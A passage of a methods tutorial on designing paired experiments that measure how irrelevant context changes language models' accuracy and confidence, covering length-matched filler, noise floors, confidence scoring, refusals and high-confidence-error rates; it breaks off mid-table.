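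If a question needs a supporting passage, that passage has to appear in both conditions. Adding irrelevant passages changes the prompt's length, the number of passages and often the position of the evidence. *Context-Length Robustness* placed the irrelevant text first to keep the evidence close to the question, and filled each prompt to exactly 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Comparing results across those lengths still mixes the effect of length with the effect of the irrelevant content.

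Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, kept the number of passages fixed instead. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, puts 1,000 questions to three small open models with five passages each time:

| Condition | The five passages |
|---|---|
| Supportive | five with the evidence |
| Degraded | three with the evidence, two same-topic passages without the answer |
| Missing | five same-topic passages without the answer |
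| Misleading | one edited to support a wrong answer, four without the answer |

Setiawan shuffled the passages so that the position of the evidence would not favour any condition. The supportive and degraded conditions are the ones to compare for the effect of irrelevant text. With a prompt that did not mention declining to answer, 56.9% of the answers matched the correct one exactly in the supportive condition and 54.9% in the degraded one. However, each question had only one or two genuine evidence passages, so copies filled the remaining slots. The degraded condition therefore had both more irrelevant text and fewer copies of the evidence, and either could explain the small drop.

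For the misleading condition, Setiawan could produce a clean edit for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. Those questions were easier, by 22.6 points on one of the two source data sets and 10.7 on the other, so Setiawan compared the missing and misleading conditions only on those 532.

The third possible baseline is the question with neutral filler of the same length as the irrelevant text. Because neutral filler is also irrelevant, this comparison shows whether the kind of irrelevant text being tested does more harm than its length alone, not whether irrelevant text does harm in general.

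*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced the irrelevant words in long prompts with blank space and found that models still did worse as the prompts grew, so length alone can matter. But blank space can lower scores much more than neutral text does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on multiple-choice questions. The model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. When the researchers left the neutral text in place but blocked the model from reading it, the score was 53.9%, probably because this leaves gaps in the prompt of a kind absent from its training data.

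The choice of filler can thus reverse a conclusion. If an irrelevant passage lowered this model's score to 50%, the passage would look 7.5 points worse than neutral text but 14 points better than blank space. Ordinary, dull, readable text is the best filler in most cases.

Experimenters also need to check that the lengths match. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) compared retrieved passages of law with irrelevant ones, but the first set of irrelevant passages was about a quarter of the intended length. The rebuilt set had a median length of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved passages, but 11 of its 398 items still contained a section that the search had retrieved for the same question.

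With a filler condition, an experimenter can estimate how much of the harm comes from content. *Back to the Question* (2026) did this for models that read images, using plain black pictures of the same size as the distracting ones. If $L_{\text{text}}$ is the harm from the irrelevant material and $L_{\text{filler}}$ is the harm from the filler, the share due to content is

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{filler}}}{L_{\text{text}}}$$

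In the invented data set, irrelevant text adds 70 wrong answers at 0.95 confidence for model B. If filler of equal length added 15, the text's content would account for the other 55, or 79% of the total. This share becomes meaningless when the total harm is close to zero, as it often is for accuracy, because the formula divides by that total.

Position may matter less than length, at least for short texts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put irrelevant text before, after and in the middle of the question, and the added text weakened the right answer by about the same amount each time. Varying the position within a pair would still be careless, since the effect could differ in longer prompts.

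### What the instruction does

Many retrieval systems use prompts that restrict the model to answering from the supplied text. If that text is irrelevant, the model will usually refuse to answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages with each question, with instructions to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". The model refused in all 147 runs, which covered 37 different questions. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly.

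The model followed its instructions when it refused to answer, and it gave no confidently wrong answers. Counting those refusals as wrong would make it look as if irrelevant text had wiped out the model's accuracy. Fasolino points out that the two conditions also had different instructions, so the comparison isn't strictly matched.

The word "only" has much of this effect by itself. Setiawan's basic prompt told the models to use only the passages. The instruction did not mention declining, although the required answer format had an "abstain" option. When the answer was missing, two of the three models answered fewer than 4% of the questions. The third, Phi-4-mini, answered 26.7% on one of the two data sets. An explicit instruction to abstain when the passages were insufficient lowered all the rates to 1% or less.

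For questions the model can answer from memory, both conditions should have the same instruction, which should allow the model to use what it knows. To study a system that restricts the model to its passages, the supporting passage must stay in both prompts. In either case, refusals should be recorded separately from wrong answers. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which Shi and colleagues found helpful, must also appear in both conditions or neither. If both include it, the result applies to a model that has been warned about irrelevant text.

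The restrictive instruction is still useful for checking whether the irrelevant texts contain clues to the answers. Before the main experiment, one can give the model each question with its irrelevant text and tell it to answer only from the text. If the model answers anyway, the text may contain a clue, or the model may have ignored the instruction and used its memory.

### Repeated runs and the noise floor

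Fasolino measured the *noise floor* by running the clean condition twice on 147 pairs of prompts, after a program confirmed that the prompts in each pair were identical. The answers matched word for word in only 88.4% of the pairs, but only one answer changed between right and wrong, with 115 correct in one run and 114 in the other. The noise floor therefore depends on what is measured, and here it was much higher for wording than for correctness.

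The same kind of check had exposed a mistake in an earlier version of the study, where a rounding formula had put one corrupted passage into every "clean" prompt. That baseline had 102 correct answers, compared with 115 in the true clean condition. Fourteen answers had changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Chance should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction, so a reviewer asked for an explanation.

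Some experimenters avoid variation between runs by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Two runs of the clean question then tend to agree, but the resulting noise floor is too low, because any small change to a prompt can change the answer when two answers are almost equally probable. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that harmless rewording changed the results more than rerunning did. Experiments that use this set-up can get a fairer noise floor by comparing the clean question with a trivially reworded version of it.

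Two runs are also too few for a reliable estimate, as *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) acknowledges about its own two-run floor. The number of answers that changed between runs ranged from 0 for one model to 32 for another, so a floor measured on one model cannot be used for another.

Noise especially distorts measures that ignore the direction of a change, such as instability. If a model gets a question right half the time and is asked it 20 times in each of two clean runs, the two success rates will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average. That whole difference counts towards instability, although nothing has changed between the runs.

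Zhang and colleagues estimated this inflation with a bootstrap. For each question, they drew one simulated clean group and ten simulated distractor groups, with replacement, from the 20 clean answers. Because all the groups came from clean answers, any apparent effect was noise. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result, the noise floor, from the real measurement. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the floor was 2.1 points for instability and 10.6 for worst-tail degradation.

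Subtracting the whole noise floor can overcorrect. If irrelevant text lowers the success rate on a question by 60 points, noise might make the measured drop 50 or 70, but these errors average out, so there is no inflation to remove. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a correction for the noise floor, not as an unbiased estimate of the effect.

Their second method estimates worst-tail degradation more directly. Selecting the tenth of the questions with the largest falls favors those where bad luck exaggerated the fall, which is regression to the mean again. To correct for this, they split the runs in each condition into two random halves, using one to pick the worst questions and the other to measure how far those questions fell. They then swapped the halves and averaged over 200 random splits. For gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro this gave 29.0 points, between the raw 36.8 and the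 corrected 26.2. The same method works for confidence, for instance to find the questions whose wrong answers gained the most confidence.

Chance can push a measure that keeps the direction of a change either up or down. To estimate how far, Setiawan used a paired bootstrap, drawing questions at random with replacement and keeping each question's results from both conditions together. Recomputing the difference 10,000 times gives a range of plausible values. For example, when misleading passages replaced missing ones, the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose by 79.7 percentage points on one data set, with a 95% interval from 74 to 85. Each question had only one answer per condition, so this interval reflects the choice of questions more than the variation between runs.

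Drawing whole questions rather than individual answers is important. Fasolino's 147 runs came from 37 questions, so treating them as independent results would have made the intervals much too narrow.

### One pair written out

Here is an invented pair with its length-matched control. The correct answer is tungsten.

| Condition | Full prompt |
|---|---|
| Clean | Answer the question at the end. You may use your own knowledge. Which chemical element has the symbol W? |
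| Distractor | Answer the question at the end. You may use your own knowledge. The periodic table in the school laboratory hangs beside the window. A teacher bought it in 2009, and two of its corners have since faded. Students repainted the frame last spring. Which chemical element has the symbol W? |
| Length-matched control | Answer the question at the end. You may use your own knowledge. The wooden bench in the village park stands beside the pond. A carpenter built it in 2009, and two of its boards have since cracked. Neighbours repainted the legs last spring. Which chemical element has the symbol W? |

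Both passages have 31 words and nearly the same sentence structure, and they appear in the same place. Models process text as tokens, so an experimenter would still have to run both passages through the tokenizer of the model under test and adjust a word or two to match the token counts. The passage about the periodic table is on the topic of the question but does not name any element or symbol.

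A search for leaks should also look for "wolfram", another name for tungsten and the source of its symbol, W. The search would still miss indirect hints, such as a periodic table hanging under an old light bulb, because the filaments of such bulbs are made of tungsten.

Each prompt would be run 20 times, with another 20 runs without added text to measure how much the results vary by chance. The full set would include many such questions and many different passages. If the model makes more confident errors with the periodic table passage than with no added text, but makes just as many with the bench passage, the topic of the passage is not the cause.

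## Reading the model's confidence the same way in both conditions

Every answer needs a confidence score, and researchers mostly use one of four: a percentage that the model states, the probability of the words in its answer, the probability of "yes" when they ask the model whether its answer is right, or the agreement among repeated answers. They need to use the same method in both conditions, but that doesn't guarantee that the scores are comparable, because irrelevant text can change any of them without making the model more or less sure.

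### The four scores and what can disturb them

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model because it needs only text output. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked for the answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 in the same reply. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) showed the model the question and its full response in a second turn, then asked how confident it was that the response was correct.

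If the model rates its confidence in a second turn, the experimenter has to decide whether to leave the irrelevant text in the prompt. Leaving it in means it can affect the rating as well as the answer, but removing it means the model rates the answer without the text that may have produced it.

Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is written. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer to trivia questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the alternative. If irrelevant text led a model to write "wolfram" instead of "tungsten", its stated confidence could change even though both words name the same element.

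The second score comes from the probability the model assigns to each token as it writes. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ that follows some text $x$, the usual score is the geometric mean:

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

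On multiple-choice questions, the experimenter can divide the probability of the chosen letter by the total for all the answer letters. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to B, 0.08 to the other letters combined, and 0.20 to words such as "The". With irrelevant text in the prompt, these probabilities become 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. The raw probability of B drops by more than a third, but the normalised score is 0.90 both times. The irrelevant text made the model more likely to start with a sentence but didn't change its preference for B over the other options. Free-text answers have no fixed list of options, so they can't be normalised this way.

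Token scores work poorly for models that reason before they answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that the answer's tokens can then look highly confident regardless of the quality of the reasoning, and scores only the reasoning. In an extreme case from *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that read images, the probability of the next answer rose almost to 1 when the prompt already contained one round of the model's reasoning and its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was reasoning, its confidence in its eventual answer was mostly close to either its starting or its final level.

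Irrelevant text also changes how much the model reasons before answering. Rodionov and colleagues found that it usually shortened the reasoning, whereas Lee and colleagues found that reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Length can also distort scores for the whole reply. For example, Lee and colleagues' entropy score uses the ten most uncertain tokens, and a longer reply has more chances to contain such tokens.

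For the third score, the experimenter asks whether a given answer is correct and compares the probabilities of the two replies:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model can become more confident in a claim just because the claim is in the prompt. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rate its confidence in ten candidate answers separately. A question's ratings often added up to more than 1, even after an adjustment for duplicates, and the totals were higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. Since the rated answer appears in the prompt in both conditions, comparing them cancels out some of this inflation. It won't all cancel if irrelevant text leads the model to answers it knows less about.

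A general bias towards "yes" or "no" can also change this score. In Wang and colleagues' image experiment, the unrelated passages made LLaVA-1.5-7B more likely to answer "no". A similar shift here would lower the scores of both right and wrong answers.

The fourth score is the share of $K$ sampled answers that match the answer being scored. It needs only text output but takes $K$ times as much computation, and with 20 samples it moves in steps of 0.05. All the samples behind one score should use the same irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues ran each question twice with each of ten texts, which suits their purpose, but pooling those 20 answers would count differences between the texts as uncertainty. The matching rule must also recognise different wordings of the same answer, or wordier replies will be counted as disagreement.

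For many commercial models, only the first and last scores are available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities, which is how such services report token probabilities, whenever the model reasons before answering. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Under the same rule, developers cannot set the temperature, which controls how much sampled answers vary.

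Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt later reported getting none from those two models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers use Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for log-probabilities, so a script could finish without an error and collect no scores. Open models that run on the experimenter's own computers allow all four methods.

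### The same answers after different text

Kim and Kang measured how much token scores depend on the text before the answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which made 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model answered every question once, under a prompt that asked for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and recomputed the answer's token score after different text. One version of the text had only the question and the word "Answer:", and another had the full original prompt followed by "Guess:".

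| Average over the 20 combinations | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of the token score | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE of the token score | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| AUROC of stated confidence (fixed) | 0.702 | 0.702 |

After the bare question, the token score was only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence looked clearly better. The token score did better than stated confidence after the original prompt, and its AUROC was higher there than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the preceding text must have changed how the answers ranked, and rescaling the scores could not undo that.

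Average calibration error barely changed, even though the mean score rose by 0.58. The scores were too low after the bare question, with a mean below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and too high after the original prompt, with a mean above accuracy in all 20. In every combination, a rescaling rule fitted to one version did worse on the other version than a rule fitted to that other version.

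Most of the change came from the instruction. With "Answer:" already before the scored answer, adding only a request for a short guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. A plausible reason is that without this request the model may tend to start a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even if the model's confidence in it is high. Also asking for a probability barely changed the ranking, but it raised the mean score from 0.663 to 0.732 when "Guess:" came before the answer.

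The effect also appeared in four larger models, one with 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, where AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average. That makes multiple-choice questions attractive for this kind of experiment. However, the bare prompt in that test already asked for only a letter, which may partly explain the smaller shift.

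Irrelevant text also changes what comes before the answer, so a shift in token confidence between the clean and distractor conditions may come from the measurement protocol. Kim and Kang did not add irrelevant text, so the size of this effect is still unknown. A well-built pair uses the same instruction in both prompts, which removes the biggest cause they found.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested a milder change. They reworded the instruction in ten ways and compared the scores of answers that kept the same meaning. Across 11 models and two of their question sets, the standard deviation averaged 0.05 to 0.06 for token scores (here the likelihood of the whole answer) and 0.01 to 0.02 for stated confidence. The stability of stated confidence is less impressive than it looks, because it also hardly changed when the answer's meaning did.

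### Scoring both answers in both contexts

One design that follows from Kim and Kang's method is to score each condition's answer in both prompts. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the symbol W with "tungsten" in the clean condition and "vanadium" in the distractor condition. The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer being scored | In the clean prompt | In the distractor prompt |
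|---|---|---|
| Tungsten (the clean answer) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Vanadium (the distractor answer) | 0.04 | 0.65 |

An ordinary comparison uses only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.65. That drop mixes a change of answer with a change of confidence in a given answer. Comparing the two cells in each row separates these changes. The irrelevant text lowered the score for tungsten by 0.60 and raised the score for vanadium by 0.61.

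On another question, the first row might be 0.50 and 0.44, and the second 0.46 and 0.48. The answer changes here too, but the model was almost evenly split to begin with, so a small shift in probability was enough to change it.

Some of this pattern is automatic. If the model always gives its most probable answer, and each answer is a single token, then the clean answer must score at least as high as the other one in the clean prompt, and the distractor answer must do so in the distractor prompt. Write $s(a, C)$ and $s(a, D)$ for the score of answer $a$ in the clean and distractor prompts, $a_0$ for the clean answer and $a_1$ for the distractor answer. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

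$$[s(a_0, C) - s(a_0, D)] + [s(a_1, D) - s(a_1, C)] \geq 0$$

The fall in the old answer's score plus the rise in the new one's can therefore never be negative, whatever made the answer change. Kim and Kang compared answers that the same model gave under two different instructions, with no irrelevant text involved. On the questions where the answers differed, this sum averaged 0.438.

The length-matched control from the previous section provides a baseline. An experimenter can build the same table with neutral filler in place of the irrelevant text and check whether the rows change as much. Without that comparison, a large change in the rows is weak evidence that the content of the irrelevant text caused it.

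Questions that get the same answer in both conditions are easier to interpret. The table then has one row, and neither prompt has an advantage because both produced that answer. If a wrong answer scores 0.60 in the clean prompt and 0.93 in the distractor prompt, the score has risen for an error the model also makes without the distractor. This result may not hold for questions where the irrelevant text changes the answer.

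The table works for stated confidence if the experimenter inserts the answer and lets the model write only the number. Inserting an answer seems to do little harm by itself. When Kim and Kang inserted the models' own answers, 96.9% of the stated values stayed the same on average. *Wired for Overconfidence* used a similar swap in a second turn, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one and changing no other words. The table works equally well for the yes/no score.

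Agreement cannot be used this way, because its four cells would only repeat how often the model gave each answer in each condition and would not measure confidence separately. For models that reason before answering, the experimenter also has to decide which reasoning to put before the inserted answer. If the reasoning moves along with the answer, as Rodionov and colleagues did with nearly finished solutions, only the prompt differs between conditions.

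Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, had already compared one fixed answer with and without added passages, some of them irrelevant. They took the correct answer $a^*$ from the data set and compared its log-probability after the question $q$ and a passage $r$ with its log-probability after the question alone:

$$G = \log p(a^* \mid q, r) - \log p(a^* \mid q)$$

Each probability here is the product of the right answer's token probabilities. The result shows how much the passage raised or lowered support for that answer. Measuring the model's confidence in a wrong answer would require scoring the answer the model itself gave.

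The top-left and bottom-right cells are still the right ones to use for the main results, because they hold the scores an operator would see. Kim and Kang likewise recommend scoring an answer with the prompt that produced it when the score decides whether to release the answer. The other two cells help explain a change in the score.

### Answers without a usable score

Some replies will have no confidence score, and irrelevant text may make such replies more common. In the invented data set, model B gives 100 wrong answers at 0.95 confidence in the distractor condition, up from 30. If 60 of those 100 replies had left out the percentage and the experimenter had dropped them, the count would be 40, and the increase would be 10 instead of 70.

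It is safer to keep answers with missing confidence scores and report a range for the number of high-confidence errors. The range is from 40, if none of the 60 are counted, to 100, if all of them are. For comparisons that need a score in both conditions, the experimenter should drop any pair with a missing score and report how many pairs were dropped and in which condition the score was missing.

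Small details of the answer format can make many replies unusable. Kim and Kang's lowest success rate in extracting both an answer and a probability was 89.8%, for a model whose long answers often hit the length limit before it gave the probability. In a version that asked for a number from 0 to 100 and required the label "Probability:", they could use only 25.9% of one model's otherwise usable replies, because it kept omitting the label. Their main version had a fallback that took the first number between 0 and 1 in the reply. This fallback is riskier when the prompt contains irrelevant text, because the model may repeat a number from that text.

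Forcing the model to use a fixed format can create a different gap. A developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that both models returned empty log-probabilities when the request enforced a JSON format. Services that do return log-probabilities often list only the most likely tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* requested the top 20. If the token for "true" is not on such a list, its probability is unknown but can't exceed that of the least likely token listed.

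When a model declines to answer and adds "confidence: 100%", the number may reflect its certainty that it doesn't know the answer rather than the probability that an answer is correct.

### Scores that cluster on a few values

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use little of the scale. Dai and Wang tested six models on three question sets, and each used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those.

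Clustering makes the count of high-confidence errors sensitive to the threshold. If a model mostly states 90 or 95, thresholds of 0.91 and 0.95 give almost the same count, while 0.90 gives a much larger one. A slight push from irrelevant text could move many answers from 90 to 95, or none. The choice of scale also matters, since the rise was smaller on Rodionov and colleagues' numerical scale. Clustering also creates ties, which AUROC counts as half. The simplest safeguard is to publish how often the model stated each value in each condition, separately for right and wrong answers.

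A coarser scale may help. Dai and Wang found that stated confidence was more informative about correctness on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100 for every model they compared, though the gain was small for some. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, scores still clustered near the top. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used ten named classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top class covers 0.9 to 1.0, so the classes work for a threshold of 0.9 but not for a higher one.

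If log-probabilities are available, the experimenter can use the probabilities of all the possible ratings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats each digit $d$ from 0 to 9 as a band of confidence and averages the midpoints:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Suppose the digits 9, 8 and 7 have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the clean condition, which gives a score of 0.90. Adding irrelevant text changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the score rises to 0.925. The most likely digit is 9 in both conditions, so the stated number alone would show no change.

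### What to settle before the first run

An experimenter who chooses the scoring rules after seeing the results can easily pick the ones that make an effect look larger or smaller. The main choices are these:

| | Fix in advance, for both conditions | Record for every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full wording, and whether a second turn keeps the irrelevant text | The exact text sent and the model version |
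| Answer | The rule for marking it, and for matching different wordings | The exact reply and its label |
| Score | The formula, the scale and the high-confidence threshold | The raw number or token probabilities |
| Sampling | Temperature, number of samples and length limit | The run and the irrelevant text used |
| Failures | How to count refusals, missing scores and numbers off the scale | The type of failure |

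Programs often process prompts in batches, padding the shorter ones to equal length. Kim and Kang found that this changed one model's token scores, so they scored that model's answers one at a time. Batching could also skew the comparison between conditions, because clean prompts are shorter than distractor prompts by design and would get more padding in a mixed batch. Scoring every prompt separately avoids this.

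A trial run on a few dozen pairs will show whether the model gives confidence scores at all, whether scores are missing more often in one condition, and whether nearly every answer gets the same score. Any later change to the prompt or the scoring rule should apply to both conditions, and the final results should exclude the trial questions.

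## Measuring the rise in high-confidence errors

In the invented data set, adding irrelevant text lowers the number of high-confidence errors, at a threshold of 0.9, from 30 to 24 for model A and raises it from 30 to 100 for model B. An experimenter can convert these counts to rates by dividing them by different totals, and whether the text appears harmful can depend on which total they choose.

### Three denominators

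Dividing the number of high-confidence errors by the number of questions gives the chance that the model answers a question confidently and wrongly. Dividing by the number of confident answers gives the share of answers passing the threshold that are wrong, and so how far a user can trust them. Dividing by the total number of errors gives the share of the model's mistakes that a confidence filter would let through.

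| High-confidence errors as a share of | Clean, A and B | Distractor, A | Distractor, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30 / 1,000 = 3.0% | 24 / 1,000 = 2.4% | 100 / 1,000 = 10.0% |
| Confident answers | 30 / 600 = 5.0% | 24 / 480 = 5.0% | 100 / 650 = 15.4% |
| Errors | 30 / 180 = 16.7% | 24 / 240 = 10.0% | 100 / 240 = 41.7% |

All three rates rise for model B and none rises for model A, but the rates can also move in opposite directions. If irrelevant text made another model so hesitant that it gave only 200 answers at 0.95 confidence, 20 of them wrong, high-confidence errors would fall from 3.0% to 2.0% of all questions but rise from 5.0% to 10.0% of confident answers. Users would see fewer high-confidence errors only because they got fewer confident answers, and each of those answers would deserve less trust.

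The best headline figure is high-confidence errors as a share of all questions, because the number of questions is the same with and without the irrelevant text. The other two rates divide by the number of confident answers or the number of errors. Irrelevant text can change both of those numbers, so these rates can move even when the count of high-confidence errors stays the same.

Published figures sometimes allow all three to be worked out. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives each a probability, on questions about what people know, believe and feel. A cut-off of 0.90 kept about 47% of its answers on each of two question sets, ToMATO and SimpleToM. On ToMATO, 1.8% of the kept answers were wrong and overall accuracy was 83.6%, so high-confidence errors occurred on about 0.8% of all questions and made up about 5% of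 all errors. On SimpleToM, 34.9% of the kept answers were wrong and overall accuracy was 59.1%, so high-confidence errors occurred on about 16% of all questions and made up about 40% of all errors. The share of answers kept did not reflect this difference between the two sets.

The share of all questions is also the product of the error rate and the share of errors that are confident. With $H$ high-confidence errors, $E$ errors and $N$ questions,

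$$\frac{H}{N} = \frac{E}{N} \times \frac{H}{E}$$

For model B, this is 18% × 16.7% = 3.0% in the clean condition and 24% × 41.7% = 10.0% in the distractor condition. The formula helps separate the effects of lower accuracy and higher confidence. At the clean-condition rate of 16.7%, the model's 240 errors with distractors would have included 40 high-confidence ones. Lower accuracy explains 10 of the 70 extra high-confidence errors, and higher confidence explains 60. (Changing confidence first attributes 25 to accuracy and 45 to confidence, so the split is only a rough guide.) Model A would also have had 40 at the clean-condition rate, but it had 24.

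The two factors can move in opposite directions. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) attacked models with misleading text and compared versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On medical questions, the attack changed more answers in the larger version of DeepSeek-R1, but a smaller share of the changed answers were highly confident. In Qwen2.5, the attack succeeded about as often in both versions, but a larger share of the changed answers were highly confident in the larger one.

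### Where refusals go

A refusal is neither right nor wrong, so it should not count as a confident answer or an error, even if it comes with a stated confidence of 100%. It still counts toward the total number of questions, because the user asked one.

Suppose irrelevant text leads a model to refuse 900 of the 1,000 questions and answer the other 100 at 0.95 confidence, with 20 wrong. High-confidence errors are then 2.0% of all questions, which looks better than the clean condition's 3.0%, but they are 20% of confident answers and 100% of errors. If the experimenter had counted refusals as errors, high-confidence errors would be only 20 of 920 errors, or 2.2%. Reports of these rates should therefore include the number of refusals. A model that refuses everything has no confident answers, so its error rate among them is undefined rather than zero, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*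 notes.

Other special categories of answer can distort the rates in the same way. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave AI agents finance questions and a folder of documents to search. The folder held either only the documents with the answer or those documents plus a lot of noise. An agent that used up its search budget had to answer anyway. The study's "confident-wrong" rate has no confidence threshold. It is the share of all answers, including forced ones, that were wrong and given before the budget ran out.

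When the folder contained noise, the confident-wrong rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 17.1% to 9.8%, but the share of all its answers that were wrong rose from 17.1% to 21.1%. The confident-wrong rate excludes answers given under a closed budget. With noise, these made up 20% of the agent's answers, and more than half of them were wrong. The confident-wrong rate alone would therefore suggest that noise had made the agent safer.

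### Choosing the threshold

The simplest way to define high confidence is to fix a round cut-off, such as 0.9, before the experiment. This makes studies easy to compare, but the cut-off has no particular meaning for any given use. Chung and colleagues call their 0.90 cut-off descriptive and say it needs checking on each task before anyone uses it to decide which answers to accept.

A threshold can also come from the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth $G$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and withholding the answer is worth nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, releasing it is worth $pG - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive when

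$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores answers by the same rule. At a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85, and abstaining scores zero.

The same weights, +1 for a right answer and −9 for a wrong one, also measure the damage. In the clean condition, releasing every answer at 0.95 confidence scores 570 − 270 = 300. With irrelevant text, it scores 456 − 216 = 240 for model A and 550 − 900 = −350 for model B. An operator of model B would do better to release nothing, which scores 0. The rule fails here because it relies on confidence matching the chance of being right, and only 84.6% of model B's answers at 0.95 are right.

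Many operators choose an acceptable error rate, find the lowest threshold that achieves it on ordinary questions, and then keep that threshold fixed. An experimenter can do the same by setting the threshold on separate clean questions and using it both with and without the irrelevant context. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* did something similar, but compared two sets of questions instead of two conditions. It calibrated a confidence filter for the open model Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then applied the filter unchanged to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, 23.0% of the answers that passed the filter were wrong on TriviaQA and 63.2% were wrong on NQ-Open.

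Resetting the threshold in the distractor condition hides this kind of failure. Suppose a model's clean scores never exceed 0.95. It gives 600 answers a score of at least 0.90, with 30 wrong, and another 150 a score between 0.85 and 0.90, with 45 wrong. Irrelevant text then adds 0.05 to every score without changing any answers. At the old threshold of 0.90, all 750 answers now pass, and the number of high-confidence errors rises from 30 to 75. If the experimenter resets the threshold so that 5% of passing answers are wrong, as before, it moves to 0.95. Only the original 600 answers then pass, including the same 30 errors, so the irrelevant text appears to have had no effect. To make this correction in practice, an operator would need to know that the prompt contained irrelevant text and have an answer key for such prompts.

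Using every threshold avoids relying on a single one. Each cell below gives the number of wrong answers out of all answers at or above the threshold.

| Threshold | Clean, A and B | Distractor, A | Distractor, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 of 600 (5.0%) | 24 of 480 (5.0%) | 100 of 650 (15.4%) |
| 0.70 | 120 of 900 (13.3%) | 120 of 800 (15.0%) | 200 of 920 (21.7%) |
| 0.40 | 180 of 1,000 (18.0%) | 240 of 1,000 (24.0%) | 240 of 1,000 (24.0%) |

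At the lowest threshold every answer passes, so the last row is just the overall error rate.

Such a curve can be very unreliable at high thresholds because few answers are left. At a threshold of 0.85, the filter in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* released only one answer on NQ-Open, and it was wrong, so the error rate was 100%. On one of Jev's question sets, none of the 33 answers above 0.90 was wrong, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%.

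A curve also has many points where a large difference could appear by chance, so it is best to choose one threshold in advance for the main test and treat the rest of the curve as descriptive. *FutureBench* (2026), which measured how often models adopt false answers from a passage, labels one comparison as its primary test and all others as exploratory.

### Following each question from one condition to the other

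The rates so far describe each condition separately. A paired design also shows which questions had different results in the two conditions. A new high-confidence error is one that appears in the distractor condition but not in the clean one. Here are model B's 1,000 questions, sorted by whether the answer was right in each condition.

| Clean answer | Distractor answer | Questions | New high-confidence errors |
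|---|---|---|---|
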